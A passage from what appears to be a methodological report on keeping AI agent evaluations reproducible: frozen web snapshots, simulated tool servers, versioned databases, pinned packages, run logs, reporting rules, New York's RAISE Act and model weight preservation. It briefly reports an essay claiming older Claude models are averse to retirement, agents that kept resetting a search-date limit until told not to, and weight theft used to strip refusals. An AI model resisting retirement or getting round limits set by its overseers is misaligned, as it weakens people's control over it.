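Copyright makes it hard to give a snapshot to other researchers, because permission to copy a web page for research doesn't necessarily include permission to distribute it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, but doesn't give them a general right to publish the copies. In the US, researchers usually have to rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. But Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to share its text with attribution.

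One solution is to publish a list of the pages instead of their contents. Wang and colleagues say they will release a list of their CC-News captures and Wikipedia versions, along with code that rebuilds the archive from them. This works as long as Common Crawl and Wikipedia keep the files. If Common Crawl removed some pages at a publisher's request, later researchers would rebuild a smaller archive and might get different search results. The list should include checksums so researchers can see what is missing.

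The team could also keep the pages on its own server and let other researchers search them there. This avoids distributing the pages, but other researchers depend on the team to keep the server running. FutureSearch asks people who want to run its benchmarks to contact the company.

Saving the pages is also becoming harder. Hundreds of news sites now limit the Internet Archive's crawler because of AI training, and they may also block a research team's. If publishers block Common Crawl too, their articles will be missing from new archives built on CC-News.

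Sites that block copying make a snapshot less like the real web, even if nothing leaks. If large newspapers are missing, agents will rely more on smaller sites and on articles that repeat the newspapers' reporting. When a site blocks the team from saving a source page, the team can ask the publisher for permission or find the same fact elsewhere. The team should also publish a list of the sites it couldn't save, so that others can judge how much of the web is missing.

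## Freezing the tools and databases that an agent calls

Stored pages are enough for the invented test because its agent only reads. Other agents call tools that compute an answer to each request, such as a weather forecast for a particular town, or that change something, such as a hotel booking. A team can't save every answer in advance because the agent decides what to ask. Instead, it can store the exchanges it has seen, run its own copy of the service, or simulate the service.

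### How ToolBench broke

The first well-documented case is ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark in which models solve tasks by calling public APIs, chosen from more than 16,000 listed on the marketplace RapidAPI. Months after its release, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to these APIs and recorded the responses, as described in *StableToolBench*.

| Result | Interfaces | Share |
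|---|---|---|
| Worked | 7,311 | 44% |
| Error in ToolBench's own processing of the documentation | 4,247 | 26% |
| No connection | 2,426 | 15% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6% |
| Inputs had changed | 591 | 4% |
| Not found | 583 | 4% |
| Other | 248 | 2% |

More than half of the interfaces failed, but the largest group of failures came from ToolBench's own software. Excluding that group, about 60% of the interfaces worked. Some of the remaining failures may have been temporary, because the "no connection" group includes timeouts and rate limits.

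Guo and colleagues also reran four published results on one group of tasks. ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, fell from a published pass rate of 57.0% with its best search strategy to 34.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same strategy fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%, which put it 19 points ahead of ToolLLaMA instead of slightly behind.

Broken interfaces probably don't explain all of this, because the grading was unstable too. Three runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo with that strategy scored between 46.5% and 55.0%. The grader also passed any attempt at a task it labeled unsolvable, and that label could change between runs. To isolate the effect of the interfaces, Guo and colleagues switched to a more stable grader and disabled up to half of the working tools, which lowered scores considerably.

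StableToolBench, a repaired version of ToolBench, puts a virtual server between the agent and the interfaces it calls. The server first looks for a stored response to the same request. If it has none, it calls the real interface, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the interface's documentation and up to five real examples. With this server in place, disabling half of the tools barely affected scores, with GPT-4's going from 69.7% to 69.9%. StableToolBench also has a new grader and keeps only 765 of the 1,100 original tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with ToolBench's.

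### Record and replay, step by step

StableToolBench's store is a form of record and replay, a technique that, as *Good to Go* (2026) notes, programmers already used for debugging and for testing web software. It works like this:

1. The team puts a small program, called a proxy, between the agent and the service.
2. During recording, the proxy forwards each request and saves it with the response, any error code and the time.
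3. The proxy gives each request a key made from the tool's name and the inputs. It sorts the inputs and drops parts that change every time, such as session numbers, so that equivalent requests get the same key.
4. During replay, the team disconnects the live service, and the proxy returns the saved response for each key.
5. If the store has no matching key, the proxy follows a rule that the team chose beforehand.

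Replaying recorded responses is a very reliable way to repeat an old run in full. *Chronicle* (2026) replayed six recorded agent failures 20 times each, with identical results and no model calls. It can also run new code at chosen points and take everything else from the record, so a developer can check whether a change to the harness fixes a failure.

A store of recorded responses covers a new model less well because the model sends requests that nobody recorded. When Guo and colleagues reran agents whose earlier requests were already in the store, about 97% of requests had a match. For newer models the figure was 76% to 91%. These rates apply to single requests, and a task usually needs several. If an agent makes five requests per task and 76% of them have a match, only about a quarter of tasks (0.76⁵) would run entirely on stored responses, assuming misses are independent. The store had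 grown to about 165,000 responses when these rates were measured. The starting version, built from ToolBench's own data, matched only 12% of requests.

Many requests have no saved response for a trivial reason, such as a different way of writing a city's name. StableToolBench simulates the missing responses and saves them with the real ones, so later users may receive a simulated response as if it were real. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning, also simulates missing responses but logs them in a separate file, so researchers can later send the same requests to the real service.

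*Firefly* (2026) answers an agent's requests only with recorded responses. A language model looks for a stored request with the same meaning, for example one that differs only in a plural, and returns its response unchanged. If there is no match, the agent gets an error. This keeps false information out of the test, but it can penalize an agent for taking a valid approach that nobody had recorded. The team should therefore report how many of each model's requests had no match, since a new model may score badly only because its requests differ from the recorded ones.

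### How faithful a simulated service is

Simulation covers every request, but the responses may be false. Three people compared responses from 70 real interfaces with StableToolBench's simulated ones and couldn't reliably tell them apart. Guo and colleagues didn't require the simulated responses to be true, and considered a reasonable invented temperature good enough for a weather tool. An invented temperature is fine for testing whether an agent chooses the right tool, but not for checking the agent's answer against the actual temperature.

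*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, a follow-up by Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), compared simulated responses with real ones using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, here on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, working from documentation, scored only 10 to 15 on successful calls. The researchers then trained MirrorAPI, a small open-weight model, on about 95,000 requests and responses. It scored 74 to 86 on interfaces from its training data but 36 on new ones. To imitate a service well, a team therefore needs to record many of the service's responses before it closes.

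Researchers ran agents on 158 tasks with the real services, with MirrorAPI as a simulator, and with GPT-4o as a simulator. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services, while scores with GPT-4o were much lower. The researchers had to write new tasks for this comparison because many of the interfaces that the old tasks used had disappeared. A team should check its simulator against the real service while that service is still running.

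A simulator that runs on a hosted model is also an external dependency. In May 2026, *Notation Matters* still used StableToolBench with a simulator based on GPT-4, although OpenAI had already retired one of the two GPT-4 Turbo versions that StableToolBench's researchers originally tried. A team can instead use MirrorAPI, a simulator it can download and keep.

### Tools that change something

Suppose an agent asks a booking tool for free rooms, books the last one and asks again. The two requests for free rooms are identical but need different responses, so a cache that matches responses to the request alone would still list the booked room as free. *TVCACHE* (2026) solves this by looking up the whole sequence of calls so far, ignoring any that don't change anything. If the sequence isn't in the cache, it can rerun all the calls in a fresh sandbox, which requires a working copy of the service.

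A local copy can respond to any request the software accepts, but returning it to an earlier state is difficult. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this with AppWorld, a benchmark whose agents use local versions of apps such as Spotify and Gmail. They reran the code from 71 recorded runs in which an agent had failed. Only 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and grade. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

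Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in the text of login tokens. Without the reset, 66 runs matched when the researchers compared only the database changes and the grade. But passing every check didn't guarantee that two copies were in the same state. Liu and Lu rebuilt one run in two ways that both passed all the checks, then ran the same short program on each copy. The program logged out with the agent's latest login token and then tried to change a playlist using the run's first token. One copy rejected the change because every login there had produced the same token, which the logout had cancelled. The other accepted it because its latest token was different from the first. The checks had missed this difference because the run printed only its first token. When saving a local copy, a team should therefore include the clock, the random seed and anything that the service or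 the agent's code holds in memory.

| Method | Fidelity | Coverage | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and replay | Exact for recorded requests | Only recorded requests; weak for tools that change state | Low, but new models need new recordings |
| Local copy | High with the real software and data; lower with a substitute | Any request the software accepts | Storing the data and keeping old software running |
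| Simulation by a language model | Plausible but possibly false | Any request | Keeping the simulator fixed and checking it against the real service |

A team could record a weather service's responses, since past forecasts don't change, and build a local substitute for a booking service. Simulation is best as a fallback for tools whose outputs don't affect the grade.

### Tool servers under the Model Context Protocol

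Several recent benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that gives the model a list of tools, with a description and the permitted inputs for each, and carries out the model's calls.

The standard format hasn't made the tools more durable. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, checked remotely hosted servers from 1,869 code repositories every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, a much faster loss than the Pew study found for web pages. Many downloadable servers also fail to run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) took 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135, and only 195 ran.

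Pinning a server's version helps only partly. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a set of 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers, pins every server and runs it in a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. But these servers pass requests on to live services. Pinning a weather server preserves the code that requests a forecast, but the weather company can still change what it returns. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on pinned servers over eleven weeks, and seven tools changed their responses. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions, possibly because a reinstall can bring in newer copies of other packages that a server uses.

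A saved server can also stop working when its dependencies break. Liu and colleagues wanted to test agents on successive versions of real servers, but many old versions no longer ran for this reason, so they had a language model write realistic updates instead. On the updated servers, GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, so a change in the tools alone can look like a considerable loss of ability. To keep their benchmark stable, the researchers left out servers that need private access keys and published the remaining 123 as a single package.

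### Citing a database that keeps changing

An agent that searches a register of clinical trials or a collection of court rulings may get a different answer every month. The Research Data Alliance, an international organization for data sharing, published a method for citing such data in 2015. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) describes the revised version. In this method, the database keeps every version of each record and the time each became visible. When someone wants to cite a result, the database stores the query with the time it ran, sorts the result in a fixed order and calculates a checksum. It then gives the query a permanent identifier that leads to a page where others can rerun it.

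Suppose a small trial register contains these records.

| Trial | Status | Visible from | Replaced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Recruiting | January 10 | – |
| T2 | Recruiting | February 2 | May 20 |
| T2 | Completed | May 20 | – |
| T3 | Recruiting | April 4 | – |

Suppose that on March 1 an agent queries a database for trials that are recruiting. The database selects the recruiting records that became visible on or before March 1 and had not been replaced by then. It returns trials T1 and T2, and stores the query, the date and a checksum under an identifier.

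In December, a reviewer uses the identifier to rerun the query for March 1. The database excludes later changes and again returns T1 and T2, and the checksum matches. If the reviewer runs the query for the current date instead, it returns T1 and T3. Both results contain two trials, so comparing only the number of trials would not detect the change, but comparing checksums does. The database gives the new result its own identifier. If the register had been legally required to delete T2, the checksum would also reveal that a record was missing.

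The dates show when each record appeared in the database, which may be later than the event itself. If T3 began recruiting in February but the register added it only in April, the March result correctly leaves it out, because an agent searching in March couldn't have found it.

Unlike record and replay, this method lets a new agent ask questions that nobody asked before and still get answers from the old data, because the harness can add the same date to every query. But the database's owner has to set it up. Rauber and Parsons also advise against queries that calculate similarity scores or averages, because another system may calculate them slightly differently. The method therefore doesn't suit search engines that rank results by similarity.

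If a database's owner doesn't keep old versions, the team can download a dated copy and run it locally. If the owner doesn't allow that, the team can save each result. Rauber and Parsons reject saved exports as a replacement for versioning because they waste storage, but an outside team may have no other choice.

Wikipedia numbers the revision created by each saved edit, and a link containing that number leads to the article's text as it stood after the edit. The team can cite this number instead of the article's name, but should still save the displayed page if a fact appears in an information box or other shared template, because Wikipedia may show the template's current content in an old revision.

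A more experimental approach is to give the agent a tool with an adjustable date. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) had agents fill in missing words in scientific abstracts using Google searches limited to different periods. For papers from 2015, the similarity between GPT-3.5's completed abstracts and the originals ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 depending on the cutoff, while GPT-4o's stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. The agents tended to reset the date until the researchers told them not to, so it would be safer for the harness to set the date where the agent can't change it. Even then, Google's date filter lets later information through, so an adjustable date is much more dependable on a database that keeps its old versions.

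### Software packages that change under a coding test

Coding tests depend on package registries, which are online collections of shared software. A task's setup file may list a package without giving a version, and the registry then normally supplies the newest suitable one. A year later, the same file can install a version that no longer includes a function the task needs. A correct solution then fails, even though the instructions and tests haven't changed.

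Changes in external dependencies have broken tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The AI company Poolside reports repairing nine tasks whose dependencies had changed since the original build (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues later audited the whole benchmark and found 28 tasks in need of repair, twelve of them because packages, online interfaces or web content had changed (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). Only four of those twelve were among the nine that Poolside repaired, perhaps because the teams ran the benchmark at different times and on different systems.

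The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than ten points, but most of the improvement came from correcting tests that had rejected valid solutions. Eight of the twelve changed tasks had no other listed defect, and their average pass rate fell by about five points after the repairs. In one of them, `overfull-hbox`, the grader had accepted wrong answers because a broken setup left it without the material it needed for comparison. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the grader was fixed. A change in dependencies can therefore raise agents' scores as well as lower them.

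Teams usually protect against changes in packages by listing the exact version of every package, including those that other packages install. The team should also keep the finished container image and copies of the packages, because a registry can withdraw a version that the setup file needs to download. Poolside stored the outside dependencies of seven Terminal-Bench tasks, which also avoided failures from download limits. If agents install packages during a task, the team also needs a local copy of the relevant part of the registry.

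A pinned version can still be the wrong one. One task in SWE-bench Verified pinned version 68.0.0 of the packaging tool setuptools, which produced a warning that made the grader fail the task. Poolside pinned version 58.0.0 instead. Another task's tests relied on a web address that had begun to refuse requests, a problem that pinning packages would not have prevented.

The best check is to run each task's known correct solution regularly, in both the stored environment and a newly built one. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check because low-cost AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had changed. The check can miss a grader that accepts everything, so the team should also confirm that a deliberately wrong solution fails. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on repairing automated software checks, retests its tasks periodically and replaces withdrawn components with the nearest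 reproducible setup, which sometimes involves changing the known correct solution. After such a change, the benchmark needs a new version number and a rerun of at least one earlier agent to link the old and new scores.

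## Keeping records and models, and who is obliged to

The team in the invented test can freeze its pages, tools and databases and save its exchanges with the hosted model, but only the provider can save the model.

### What the harness should save

The harness should save the items below during the run, because nobody can reconstruct most of them later.

| What to save | What it should include | Use after the services are gone |
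|---|---|---|
| Requests | The complete text sent to the model, the tool descriptions and all settings, including defaults | Sending the same request to another model |
| Responses | Everything the service returned, including the model name, the time and the reason the answer ended | Checking which model answered and whether it was cut short |
| Tool use | Each tool's name, inputs and result, in order | Telling a bad search from a bad answer |
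| Grading | The judge's full request and response as well as the grade | Checking a grade or regrading the answer |
| Failures | Errors, refusals, timeouts and retries | Separating blocked access from wrong answers |
| Code | Exact versions of the harness, scorer, analysis scripts and their packages | Recalculating the score |

Small differences in the text of a request can have large effects. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) cites research in which the formatting of a prompt changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The team should therefore save the finished prompts as well as the template that produced them.

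OpenAI's responses can include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the provider's current setup. It is worth saving because a new fingerprint is a sign that something has changed. However, as Baltes and colleagues point out, nobody can use an old fingerprint to restore the old setup. Commercial agents may also hide some of their tool calls, in which case the team should record what it couldn't observe.

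These records take up little space. If the agent sends 20 requests per question and each exchange takes 100 kilobytes, a run of 200 questions produces 400 megabytes.

Before publishing the records, the team has to remove its access keys and any personal information. Baltes and colleagues want researchers to mark every passage they alter. The team should also keep the originals privately, because a judge model might grade an altered answer differently. Because of copyright, the team may have to leave out the contents of the web pages the agent read and publish only a list of them. It could add the short passages that support each answer and let reviewers consult the full text on request.

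### A study that anyone can recalculate

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) used hosted models from DeepSeek, Google and Z.ai as judges in July 2026. Every number in the paper comes from a single log of about 17,800 model calls, which Ballı put on OSF, a public research archive, with five analysis scripts.

The log stores each response under the judge's name and prompt, so the scripts can replay the responses without calling the providers. A reader can therefore recalculate the results at no cost, even after all three companies have retired the models. Ballı called two of the models by aliases, but recorded which version each alias pointed to and noted that neither alias switched versions during the study.

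Each judge had to pick the accurate answer from a pair, one true to a short passage and the other deliberately wrong. GLM, the Z.ai model, chose correctly in 96% of the English pairs but only 64% of the Turkish ones. The gap first appeared in a sample of 50 Turkish pairs and remained with 500. DeepSeek's model had written the Turkish answers. When Ballı had Google's Gemini write them instead, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular.

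In fact, GLM had no such trouble. Ballı read some of the saved text and found that none of DeepSeek's wrong answers was usable. Of them, 81% were the beginning of a stock phrase such as "of course", and 12% copied the correct answer. Ballı's program had limited DeepSeek's responses to five tokens, enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B" but too few for a model to write an answer. After Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and tightened the instructions, GLM chose correctly in all 80 pairs of a new test.

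Recalculating the original result from the log would have produced the same 32-point gap and confirmed a false finding. But Ballı could find the mistake only because the log contained the answers as well as the grades.

Ballı argues that no mechanical check can tell a truncated answer from a short but complete one, so somebody has to read a sample. This may be too pessimistic, because most services report whether an answer ended naturally or reached its length limit. A script that checked that field would probably have caught the fault on the first day. Reading a sample is still worthwhile because it can reveal faults that nobody thought to check for.

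The number of items to read depends on how common the fault is. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items all look fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a reader needs

n ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This gives 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for each combination of model, language and prompt template. In the invented test, reading 20 answers would give an 88% chance of noticing a fault that affects one answer in ten.

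If a program looks up logged responses only by model and prompt, it will also reuse old truncated answers after someone changes the length limit. Ballı avoided this by adding a label to the new requests. Including every setting in the lookup key is safer, along with a run number so that repeated runs of a question don't overwrite one another.

### What a log can't prove

Readers can use a log to check that the published numbers follow from the saved responses, but not that the responses are genuine, because anyone can edit a text file. The team can publish a checksum of the log on the day it finishes the run. If the log still matches two years later, nobody has changed it since the checksum was published, but the team could have changed it before then.

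The published record may also be incomplete. Suppose the team ran the agent five times, scored between 57% and 62%, and published only the log of the best run. The log would be genuine and the arithmetic correct, but the score would be misleading. Numbering every run and saving the abandoned ones makes this kind of selection harder to hide. A second group's run, done while the model is still available, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the first team's honesty.

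A log also can't show how a model would respond to new prompts, which seriously limits its use for checking safety claims. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 196 of 200 dangerous requests. With the full log, an outsider can count the refusals and judge whether the requests were realistic. But an outsider who suspects that the model would have complied if the requests had been worded differently can only test that by running the model.

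### What reporting guidelines ask for

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues require authors to report the exact model version, the settings they chose and the date of the study, and to publish their prompts. They recommend also reporting default settings and checksums, and providing full logs of requests and responses. For benchmarks that test agents, they recommend detailed records of tool calls only for representative runs.

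A team could therefore follow every compulsory rule and still publish a score that nobody can check. The guidelines make full logs optional partly because some logs contain private information and some commercial tools don't show what they do. Neither reason applies to most of the invented test's records, since the questions aren't private and the team's own harness handles every exchange. It would be reasonable to make full logs compulsory for benchmarks like this one.

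Under one of the guidelines' principles for reviewers, researchers may study a closed product but must fully disclose their scientific instruments. Taken literally, this principle would rule out hosted judge models, because a judge model is an instrument and nobody outside the provider can fully disclose a hosted one. But Baltes and colleagues elsewhere accept incomplete information about commercial models if researchers acknowledge the gaps, so they probably don't mean to forbid hosted judges.

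Other fields have made their own rules. Medicine has TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for healthcare studies that use language models. In human-computer interaction, guidelines by Navarro and others tell authors to disclose a prompt according to how central it is to their claims. This saves authors time and space, but a prompt that seems minor can turn out to matter. For example, Ballı's instructions for writing wrong answers would have seemed minor until the answers were found to be broken.

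In behavioural science, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) published a consensus checklist, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Two of them, Killian McLoughlin and M. J. Crockett, also co-wrote a comment in Nature Reviews Psychology, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), which urges psychologists to prioritize open models as well as standardize their reporting. With good reporting, a later researcher can identify exactly which model a study used, but still can't run it if the model was closed and its provider has retired it.

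Baltes and colleagues take a middle position, accepting closed models but asking for an open one as a baseline. This suits software engineering, where researchers often want to know how well a particular commercial product works. A psychologist who uses a model only to sort interview answers usually has less need for a closed one.

The available evidence on compliance is discouraging. Angermeir and others examined 85 papers about language models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Only 18 both used OpenAI's models and provided their materials. Five of those had materials complete enough to run, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the original results of any of them. Evertz and others looked for common mistakes in 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering from 2023 and 2024. They found at least one mistake specific to language models in every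 paper, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of these mistakes. All these papers came out before the 2025 guidelines, so the figures don't show whether the guidelines help.

### What journals and archives can do

Journals can ask for records before publication, when the model is often still running. But Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat missing versions, settings or logs as a minor revision in most cases. That is sensible for a missing date, which the authors can look up, but too lenient for missing responses, which they can't collect again if the provider retires the model during peer review. To avoid this, a journal could require the raw responses at submission and ask for the model's retirement date at the same time.

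ACM's 2026 authorship policy requires authors to describe in the methods section any AI they used in the research itself. Readers then know that a model was involved, but they can't recalculate the result from a description alone. ACM's badge for reproduced results shows that another team once confirmed a paper's result. If that happens in 2026 and the provider retires the model in 2027, the paper still has the badge, but nobody can repeat the work.

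Public archives such as OSF, Zenodo and Figshare can store logs. Bouzenia and Pradel, for example, converted the records of three software engineering agents into a common format and released 120 complete runs with 2,822 model interactions. Baltes and colleagues prefer open formats with public documentation, because a file that only one company's tool can read may become useless when the company changes the tool.

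Archives can store open-weight models too. Funders could pay for storage and for a second group to run important tests before a model is retired. That would usually cost much less than trying to recover a retired model.

### New York's vanished duty to keep test records

New York came close to requiring some AI developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also called the RAISE Act, would have applied this requirement to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train the most powerful models. They would have had to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

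Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and lawmakers agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the changes on March 27, 2026. They take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's replacement text, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and omits the replication requirement.

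| | Original article | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must keep | Its full safety protocol, and detailed records of tests and results | Information it removed from documents published under the law |
| For how long | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Must the records allow others to repeat the test procedure? | Yes | No |
| What it must publish about tests | The testing procedure, with permitted redactions | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
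| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The replacement gives the public more information in one respect, because the original didn't require developers to publish their test results. But a summary isn't enough to check a test. If a developer publishes one paragraph saying that its model passed a biological weapons test, and redacts nothing, the replacement doesn't require it to keep the questions, the model's answers or the grades. If the developer redacts a sentence of that paragraph, it has to keep the sentence for five years.

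The difference in retention periods is also larger than it looks. If a developer deployed a model for six years, the original article would have required it to keep the test records for eleven years. The replacement doesn't specify when its five years begin. If they begin when the developer publishes the document, it could delete the information while people are still using the model.

Even the original, which required records that would let a third party repeat the procedure, would have given third parties no right to see them. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the safety protocol, but the article didn't mention access to the underlying test records. It also didn't require developers to keep the model itself, so an investigator might have been unable to rerun a test three years after the model's retirement, even with complete instructions.

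Fuller records could still become compulsory in two ways. First, the replacement requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. If a developer promises in its framework to keep complete test logs, the state can fine it for failing to do so. Second, Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the law, which it might use to require fuller records.

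According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the replacement closely tracks California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), with a few important differences.

### What Anthropic has promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic voluntarily promises to preserve the weights (the files that contain a model's parameters) of every model it has publicly released. The promise also covers future models that see significant use inside the company, and it lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists.

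Anthropic could therefore bring a retired model back, but the commitment gives researchers no right to use one. Anthropic lists the loss of research on past models among the harms of retirement, and explains that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. As of December 2026, it says only that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

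Anthropic has made one exception so far. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that the model would stay available after its retirement in January 2026. Paying users can still reach it through Anthropic's chat website, and researchers can apply for API access. Anthropic says it intends to grant this access generously, but it hasn't committed to keeping other models available after they retire.

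For an evaluation, API access is much more useful than access through the website, where hidden instructions may affect the answers. But researchers have to apply for it, and the company whose claims they want to check decides whether to approve them. Anthropic also chose Opus 3 largely for its character and popularity with users, and a programme designed for reproducibility would probably have started with a different model.

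Some people want old models kept for reasons other than reproducibility. Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, that many older Claude models are averse to being retired and that retiring them disrespects them. Anthropic also gives the possible welfare of its models as a reason for its commitment to preserve them, though it calls this the most speculative reason. Someone who wants to repeat a test can support preservation without taking a position on model welfare, but may need different things from it. For example, letting an old model write essays, as Anthropic has done with Opus 3, doesn't help anyone check an old score.

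The exceptions that OpenAI has made or offered, such as its research programme for Codex, also depend on the company's agreement.

### Keeping the weights and keeping the model running

Storing a model costs far less than running it. If a model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, its weights fill 2 terabytes, or a few ordinary hard drives. To run the model, the provider has to load them into the memory of specialized chips. If each chip holds 80 gigabytes, the model needs at least 25 of them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, running one copy on 25 chips for a year costs $438,000.

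Most research doesn't need a model that runs all year. If the provider ran the same model for eight hours once a month, the chips would cost $4,800 a year, about 1% of the cost of running it all year. Anthropic's point about cost therefore applies mainly to models that are always available. In the comments on the LessWrong essay *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader thought that restarting old models occasionally would have most of the costs of running them all the time. Another replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, but agreed that costs would rise if the old software was difficult to reinstall.

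The software may well be harder to preserve than the weights. A working model also needs the program that converts text to tokens and the program that runs the calculations, and newer chips may not support the old versions. Repeating an old evaluation also requires the hidden instructions, safety filters and default settings that the provider used at the time. Anthropic's commitment covers the weights but doesn't mention any of these. A provider that saved only the weights might restore a model whose answers differ from those researchers recorded.

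Open-weight models are easier to restart. In an example from Baltes and colleagues, a researcher needs only a model's exact name and a single command to download and run it, and can use a checksum to confirm that the files are the same.

Old logs can help show whether a restored model behaves as it used to. If the team in the invented test saved 250 answers to fixed prompts before retirement, the provider can give the restored model the same prompts and compare the two sets of answers with the statistical tests described earlier. The provider could restart each stored model once a year and run this check. If a model fails, the engineers who worked on it may still be at the company and able to repair it.

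### Escrow and research access

A company's promise to keep model weights for as long as it exists doesn't protect them if it goes bankrupt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights if it closes and hold them until they are safe to release. This would be a form of escrow, in which an independent custodian holds an asset and releases it only under conditions agreed in advance.

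An escrow could also serve researchers while the company is still in business:

1. When the provider releases a model, it gives the custodian the weights, the software, the hidden instructions and the default settings.
2. The custodian runs a set of prompts on its copy and on the public service, and compares the answers. This has to happen before retirement, since afterwards nobody could tell whether the provider had deposited the right model.
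3. After retirement, a researcher sends the custodian a test.
4. The custodian runs the test and returns the answers. The researcher never receives the weights.

The main objection to giving an outside archive a copy of a model's weights is that they could be stolen. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and a university or public archive may be less secure than the company that built the model. A thief who gets the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and train away its refusals. Encryption and offline storage reduce the risk, but the custodian has to decrypt the weights to run a test. For the most capable models, it may be safer for the provider to keep the only copy and let an independent group supervise the tests on the provider's computers.

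People can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a distillation attack, someone collects a large number of the model's answers and uses them to train another model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts, and says that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by around 90% to 99%. Such campaigns could also exploit research access, so the custodian would need to check applicants and limit the number of requests. These limits needn't prevent ordinary evaluations. Five runs of the invented test would take about 20,000 requests if each question needed 20, and a researcher could state this number in the application.

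A retired model is usually less attractive to copy than the newest one, but it may still be dangerous. If it could help someone make a weapon in 2026, it could still do so in 2030. Logs of dangerous tests have the same problem, because they may contain harmful instructions the model gave. A custodian could let approved reviewers read these logs in a secure room, so that an outsider could confirm a developer's count of refusals without making the instructions public.

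Privacy is easier to protect if the custodian holds only models and test records. A provider's ordinary logs contain its customers' conversations, which nobody needs to repeat a benchmark. Copyright problems are harder to avoid, because tool results contain other people's web pages and copyright owners might object to a custodian keeping a copy of a model trained on their work.

A custodian could cover its costs by charging for each run, as cloud companies do, with funders paying for researchers who can't afford it. Under the assumptions above, a ten-hour test on the trillion-parameter model would cost $500 in chip time, not including staff and security. Staff would probably be the larger expense, because keeping old software working takes skilled people even in months when nobody requests a test.

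The cost would be easier to justify if access began with the models researchers have used most, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in biomedicine. Each name covers several versions, so this would mean keeping more than two sets of weights, but still only a small fraction of the models companies have released.

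## Repeating an old evaluation and judging the result

Someone who wants to check an old evaluation usually has a paper, some files and the names of outside services, some of which have closed. Checks that don't need those services should come first, because they are cheap and may reveal an error before anyone pays for a new run.

### The order of work

Before opening the files, the reviewer should write down the claim they want to test. "The agent scored 60%" and "Search helps the agent" need different evidence, and a reviewer who chooses between them after seeing the new score will be tempted to pick whichever one survived. The work then goes in this order:

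1. Check what survives. Open the files, try every link and send one request to each service. Code disappears too. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, reviewed 918 AI papers and estimated that 6.72% of their links to code were empty or broken up to three years after publication.
2. Recalculate the published score from the stored grades. If the numbers don't match, the fault lies in the records or the analysis, and a new run won't fix it.
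3. Rescore the stored answers with the original scorer, if it still exists, and with its replacement. The answers are the same, so any change beyond the scorer's normal variation comes from the scoring.
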